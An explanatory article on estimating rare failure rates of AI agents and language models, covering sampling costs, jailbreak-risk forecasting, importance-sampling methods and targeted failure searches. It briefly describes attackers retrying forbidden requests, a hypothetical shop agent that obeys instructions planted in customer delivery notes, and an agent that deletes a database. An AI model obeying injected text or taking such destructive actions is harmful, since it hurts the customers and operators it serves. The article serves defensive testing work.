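A failure that happens in a small share *p* of scenarios takes about 3/*p* uniform draws to trigger at least once with 95% probability. The table assumes each run costs 50 cents.

| Share of scenarios that fail | Draws for a 95% chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 (the planted fault) | 898 | $449 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $15,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $1.5 million |
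| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $1.5 billion |

A very rare failure can have an ordinary cause. If a fault occurs only when six variables each take one particular value out of ten, it appears in one scenario in a million when there are no constraints. A covering array guaranteed to include that combination would also need at least a million tests.

Uniform sampling helps when a failing scenario is rare in real use but fairly common in the domain, as may be true of the planted fault.

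Suppose the agent deletes a customer's record in one run out of 100,000, whatever the scenario. A test of 300 runs has a 0.3% chance of showing the failure, whether the tester runs 300 scenarios once each or one scenario 300 times. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300,000 runs. If the agent did this in only 1 in 300 scenarios, and in only 1 in 1,000 runs of those, the tester would need about 900,000 runs for the same chance.

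Even thousands of clean runs don't rule out rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a test that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.11%, which would allow more than 1,000 failures in a million runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day.

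Drawing more scenarios cannot reveal failures that occur only outside the domain. The shop's table has no variable for the delivery notes that customers can attach to an order. An agent that obeys instructions a fraudster types into those notes could still pass all 8,100 scenarios.

### Harm and opponents

A failure rate counts every failure equally, so it is a poor measure of harm when one kind of failure does most of the damage. Suppose an agent with a much larger domain makes a $20 mistake in 5% of scenarios and deletes the order database in one scenario in a million, which costs $50 million. The average cost per uniformly drawn scenario is $1 for the small mistakes and $50 for the deletion. A sample of 300 scenarios has a 99.97% chance of missing the deletion, so the tester will almost certainly estimate the average cost at about $1 instead of $51. A new version that makes half as many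 small mistakes would appear to halve the average cost but would reduce it by only 1%.

If 300 draws produce no deletion, the 95% upper confidence limit on the frequency of deletions is about 1%. At $50 million per deletion, the average cost could still be as high as $500,000 per scenario, so the confidence limit doesn't help in deciding whether to release the agent.

An average failure rate also doesn't measure the risk from an opponent who chooses the scenario. A fraudster who knows a combination that makes the agent fail, and can bring it about, will use it every time, so the agent will fail in 100% of those attempts even if it fails in only 1 in 300 scenarios across the domain. Without that knowledge, a fraudster who tries scenarios at random needs about 300 attempts on average to find a failure, and each attempt may take little money or effort.

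Attackers can also exploit rare behavior reliably by trying many times. If a request for forbidden information works 1% of the time, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the combined risk over many queries can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed.

### Failures nobody thought to look for

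Testing only the scenarios that look dangerous requires the tester to predict where the danger is, and few people would guess that a payment timeout can lead to a wrong payment. A uniform sample can still trigger this fault, and the oracle will report it because it compares the result with the correct end state instead of checking a list of known dangers.

Searches guided by earlier failures work best when the failures have something in common. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) had a language model choose test conditions using a statistical model's estimates of where failures were likely and where it was still uncertain. They tested this on an image classifier that recognized digits in ten colors. In each experiment, they left about ten of the 100 digit-color combinations out of its training data. The search worked much better when the missing combinations shared a digit or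 a color than when they were scattered at random.

Martin and colleagues also tested a system that detects other aircraft, using 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather. The guided search found failures faster than a version that made some of its choices at random. But they warn that a search that exploits patterns can miss failures that don't follow those patterns. Mixing in random choices reduces this risk but makes the search somewhat slower.

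The planted fault would be hard for a guided search to find. All 27 failing scenarios share four values, and the agent behaves correctly if any one of them is different, so there are no near misses to guide the search to the first failure. Until it finds one by luck, the search has no advantage over uniform draws. After that, it can use the shared values to find the others quickly.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

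Jones and colleagues use a small test to estimate how likely the worst query in a much larger deployment is to produce unwanted behavior. To study the rare inputs that cause such failures, they estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model's answer shows the behavior. A query that seems harmless after one answer may still have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The largest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so they can extrapolate from the test to the deployment.

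Suppose the largest probability is 10<sup>−4</sup> among 100 queries and 10<sup>−3</sup> among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it shrinks by a quarter again with every further factor of ten:

- 10,000 queries: 10<sup>−2.25</sup>, or 0.6%
- 100,000 queries: 10<sup>−1.69</sup>, or 2%
- a million queries: 10<sup>−1.27</sup>, or 5%

The method takes the ten highest probabilities in the test set and converts each probability *p* to −ln(−ln *p*). This pattern is a straight line on that scale, so the method fits a line to the converted values and extends it.

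Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the largest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

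Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

The forecast depends on only ten queries, so it can change a lot if the tester draws different ones. It also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false when an attacker adapts to the model's answers. Finally, it relies on near misses, scenarios in which the agent fails only some of the time. The shop's agent has none, because it always fails in 27 scenarios and never in the other 8,073. If the sample contains none of the 27, every measured probability is zero and there is no trend to extend.

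### Sampling from an altered model

Several methods from 2026 estimate how often a model produces a rare output from a fixed prompt. They don't search for rare scenarios, and the tester has to define the failure in advance.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to fail more often, then sample from the copy and use importance weights to correct for the difference. Suppose the original model fails once in a million runs and the copy fails once in ten. If the copy makes every way of failing more likely by the same factor, each failure has a weight of 1/100,000. In 128 runs the copy fails about 13 times, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is 13/100,000 divided by 128, or about one in a million.

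The training requires a signal that tends to increase as the failure becomes more likely, but not examples of the failure itself. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and delete important data, the signal could be the probability of issuing a delete command. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model, and the program strengthens this penalty when the weights become too uneven.

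Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word, because its true probability can be computed accurately even when it is one in a billion. For one group of events, with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, their method needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the training of the copy, their method used about 950 times less computation.

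For common events, the training takes more computation than it saves. In a series where three words had to appear in a given order, the method used about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling for an event with a probability of 0.26%. It began to use less than ordinary sampling at a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000.

The estimate goes badly wrong if the copy misses an important way of failing. Suppose an agent deletes the database once in a million runs, using a cleanup script in 90% of those cases and a typed command in the rest. The copy learns to type the command in 10% of its runs but uses the script as rarely as the original agent does. A sample of 1,000 runs then contains about 100 deletions, each with a weight of one in a million, so the estimate is one in 10 million. This is ten times too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

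Long runs make the weights harder to control. A model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and the weight of a run is the product of one factor per token. If each factor were 1.01, the weight would be about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues tested texts of up to 50 tokens, but an agent's run can be far longer.

#### Failures that fine-tuning has made rare

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a model produces rare outputs after its developer has fine-tuned it to fail less often. Fine-tuning changes the probability of each possible next token, and their method, ALE, applies this change in reverse. Reversing the change fully gives the original model, and going further gives a model that fails more often than the original.

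In the main example, a model has to write code that compares two secret tokens safely. At 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) were unsafe. ALE relies on the assumption that each step back toward the fine-tuned model divides the failure rate by the same factor. If that factor were 5, the fine-tuned model would fail about once in 58,000 runs. ALE estimates the factor from the same 124 failures by calculating how the probability of each failing answer changes with the size of the step.

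With about 1,000 labeled answers per estimate, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The rarest failures occurred a few times in 100,000 runs.

In one programming task, the amplified model's failures included none of the failing programs that the fine-tuned model wrote. An estimate based on importance weights was about 77 times too low, while ALE's was 1.3 times too high. In another task, ALE's estimate was eight times too low. When the amplified failures included nearly all of the fine-tuned model's failures, importance weights were usually more accurate than ALE, which once overestimated the failure rate by a factor of five.

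ALE needs the token probabilities of both versions of the model, so only the developer can use it unless the weights are open. It also can't measure a failure that the fine-tuning didn't affect. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on Qwen3-8B with short pieces of code.

### Steering samples of the original model

It is also possible to find rare outputs without training a second model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from physics that repeatedly edits a text. At each step, a program cuts the text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and decides at random whether to keep it. The rule for this decision makes the program visit a text *x* with probability proportional to

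*p*(*x*) e<sup>*bφ*(*x*)</sup>

where *p*(*x*) is the model's own probability for the text, *φ*(*x*) is a score, and *b* sets how strongly the program favors high scores. Dorman and colleagues ran the program with several values of *b* and combined the results with weights to recover the original distribution.

One experiment measured how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. The method found texts many times rarer than ordinary sampling could find with the same number of tokens, about as many as in 4.2 million ordinary stories. It also found a failure in which the model got stuck repeating the syllable "ru" dozens of times, yet gave these texts a high probability. Some estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly 100% when the program ran twice as long, so they are probably accurate only to an order of magnitude.

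The method needs a score that increases gradually as the text approaches the failure, because a score that is 0 for every harmless text and 1 for every failure doesn't show which harmless texts are closer to failing. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their word events, it never produced an event with a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

Liu and colleagues change only which unfinished answers the model continues, not how it generates text. Suppose the model has started 100 answers, each with a weight of 1%, and ten of them look like they might become harmful. The program copies some of these risky answers and drops some of the others until there are 50 of each. The risky answers still have a total weight of 10%, so each now has a weight of 0.2%, and each of the others has a weight of 1.8%. The model then continues all 100 answers, and the program regroups them at the next checkpoint.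 The estimate is the total weight of the answers that turn out to be harmful.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it less precise. They tested this on a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. The best versions grouped early drafts by the model's internal activations and needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. A version that used only a toxicity score needed about 2.6 times as many as ordinary sampling, probably because the score is not very informative when a story has barely begun. Random grouping needed more than five times as many.

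This method lets the tester change the definition of a failure later. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold in another experiment and reused the old samples, their estimates were off by 1% to 14% at the lowest threshold. Estimates from two methods that had steered the model toward the original definition were off by about 60%.

For the shop's agent, the checkpoints could come between tool calls. Copying a half-finished run would then require copying the database as well as the conversation.

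### Searching for failures

A tester who only wants to find failures, not measure how common they are, doesn't have to spread the runs uniformly. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) looked for ordinary prompts with rare bad outputs. They ran 5,694 safety prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate test. The share of unsafe answers was nearly the same in both (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

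Of the 4,923 prompts that looked safe after five runs, 790 later failed. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of those five runs to predict which ones would fail. The 10% of prompts it ranked highest contained 25.4% of the 790, 2.5 times as many as a random choice would. Simply ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did almost as well. On a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the program found 1.9 times as many such prompts as a random choice would.

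A tester who reran only the top 10% would have missed three quarters of the hidden failures on Qwen. The ranking is based on failures seen in the first few runs, so a different kind of failure may rank near the bottom. The automated judge is another weakness, since it agreed with a person on only 80% of the answers in a separate check. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000 at random, 14% of perfectly safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 runs, close to the 16% found for Qwen. Random errors are probably rarer than one in 1,000, because only 3.8% of the prompts that looked safe on Gemma later failed.

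Engineers of physical systems use falsification to search for a single run that breaks a stated requirement. They aim to find a rare input that causes such a run, using as few simulations as possible. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) treats this search as planning a route that takes the tested system and its environment to a violation. The paper's program extends partial runs step by step instead of starting every simulation from the beginning. It outperformed other methods in tests on a simulated car whose neural network was supposed to avoid obstacles.

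Finding a violation proves that the agent can fail, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that it is safe, and neither result measures how often it fails. Elimelech and colleagues note that the search is often hardest when the controller is well trained. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong part of the input space.

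### Half uniform, half targeted

A tester can combine a search with a valid estimate by using half the draws for each. Let *u*(*y*) be the uniform probability of scenario *y*, and *t*(*y*) the probability that the targeted search draws it. A draw from the combined design produces *y* with probability ½*u*(*y*) + ½*t*(*y*), so its importance weight is

*w*(*y*) = *u*(*y*)/(½*u*(*y*) + ½*t*(*y*)) = 2*u*(*y*)/(*u*(*y*) + *t*(*y*))

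Since *t*(*y*) can't be negative, the weight can't exceed 2. The tester adds up the weights of the failed draws and divides by the number of draws, as in the estimate for real use. Dorman and colleagues use the same kind of weight to combine samples from several distributions.

The limit of 2 prevents one unlucky draw from distorting the estimate too much. If a tester used only a targeted search that drew some failing scenario at a hundredth of the uniform probability, that scenario would have a weight of 100, and drawing it once in 300 draws would add 33 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. With the combined design, one failure can add at most 0.67 points. At worst, 300 combined draws are about as precise as 150 uniform ones.

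Suppose the shop's tester suspects that refunds go wrong when a tool times out. The tester draws the targeted half uniformly from the 540 scenarios with both a refund and a timeout, which include all 27 failing scenarios. Each of the 540 is 15 times as likely in a targeted draw as in a uniform draw over the whole domain, so each has a weight of 2/(1 + 15), or 1/8. Every other scenario has a weight of 2.

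The tester can expect 7.5 failures in 150 targeted draws, compared with 0.5 in 150 uniform draws. The estimate from the targeted draws has an expected value of 1 in 300, which is the true rate, and is about as precise as an estimate from 2,500 uniform draws.

The table compares this design with the alternatives and includes the case where the tester suspects vague cancellation requests instead and so searches the wrong scenarios.

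| 300 draws | Chance of triggering the fault if the search aims at refunds with a timeout | Chance if it aims at vague cancellations | Upper limit on the failure rate if all 300 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uniform | 63% | 63% | 0.99% |
| Half uniform, half targeted | 99.97% | 39% | 2.0% |
| All targeted | Almost 100% | 0% | Above 93% |

The last upper limit is so high because an all-targeted sample leaves more than 93% of the domain untested. The tester can also choose other proportions. If a share *c* of the draws is uniform, no weight exceeds 1/*c*, so a test with 80% uniform draws has a maximum weight of 1.25.

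The tester must be able to calculate *t*(*y*) for every drawn scenario, including those from the uniform half. This is easy if the search draws from a list or uses explicit weights on the values in the table. The search may also learn from earlier results, as long as the program fixes the probabilities before each draw. The estimate is still correct on average, but the draws are no longer independent, so the usual confidence limits don't apply to the combined sample. When a language model or a route planner picks the scenarios, the probabilities may be unknown. The tester can still fix any faults such a search finds, but should estimate the failure rate from the uniform half alone.

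The savings are much larger for a catastrophe that occurs in one scenario in a million. If the tester's suspicion raises that probability to 1 in 1,000 in the targeted half, about 6,000 draws have a 95% chance of triggering the catastrophe and cost $3,000 instead of $1.5 million. Each draw that triggers it has a weight of about 0.002. If the catastrophe is the $50 million deletion, the tester can expect three deletions in the 6,000 draws. Each contributes about $17 to the estimated average (its cost times its weight, divided by 6,000), so the three add up to the correct average of $50 per scenario.

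If the suspicion is wrong, only the 3,000 uniform draws can trigger the deletion, and the probability that they do is 0.3%. A search can also find scenarios outside the table, for example if the tester asks people to attack the agent in any way they like. One of them might find that the agent obeys instructions in delivery notes. That scenario has a uniform probability of zero and therefore a weight of zero, so the discovery doesn't change the estimated failure rate. But the tester can then add delivery notes to the table, and the next uniform sample will include them.
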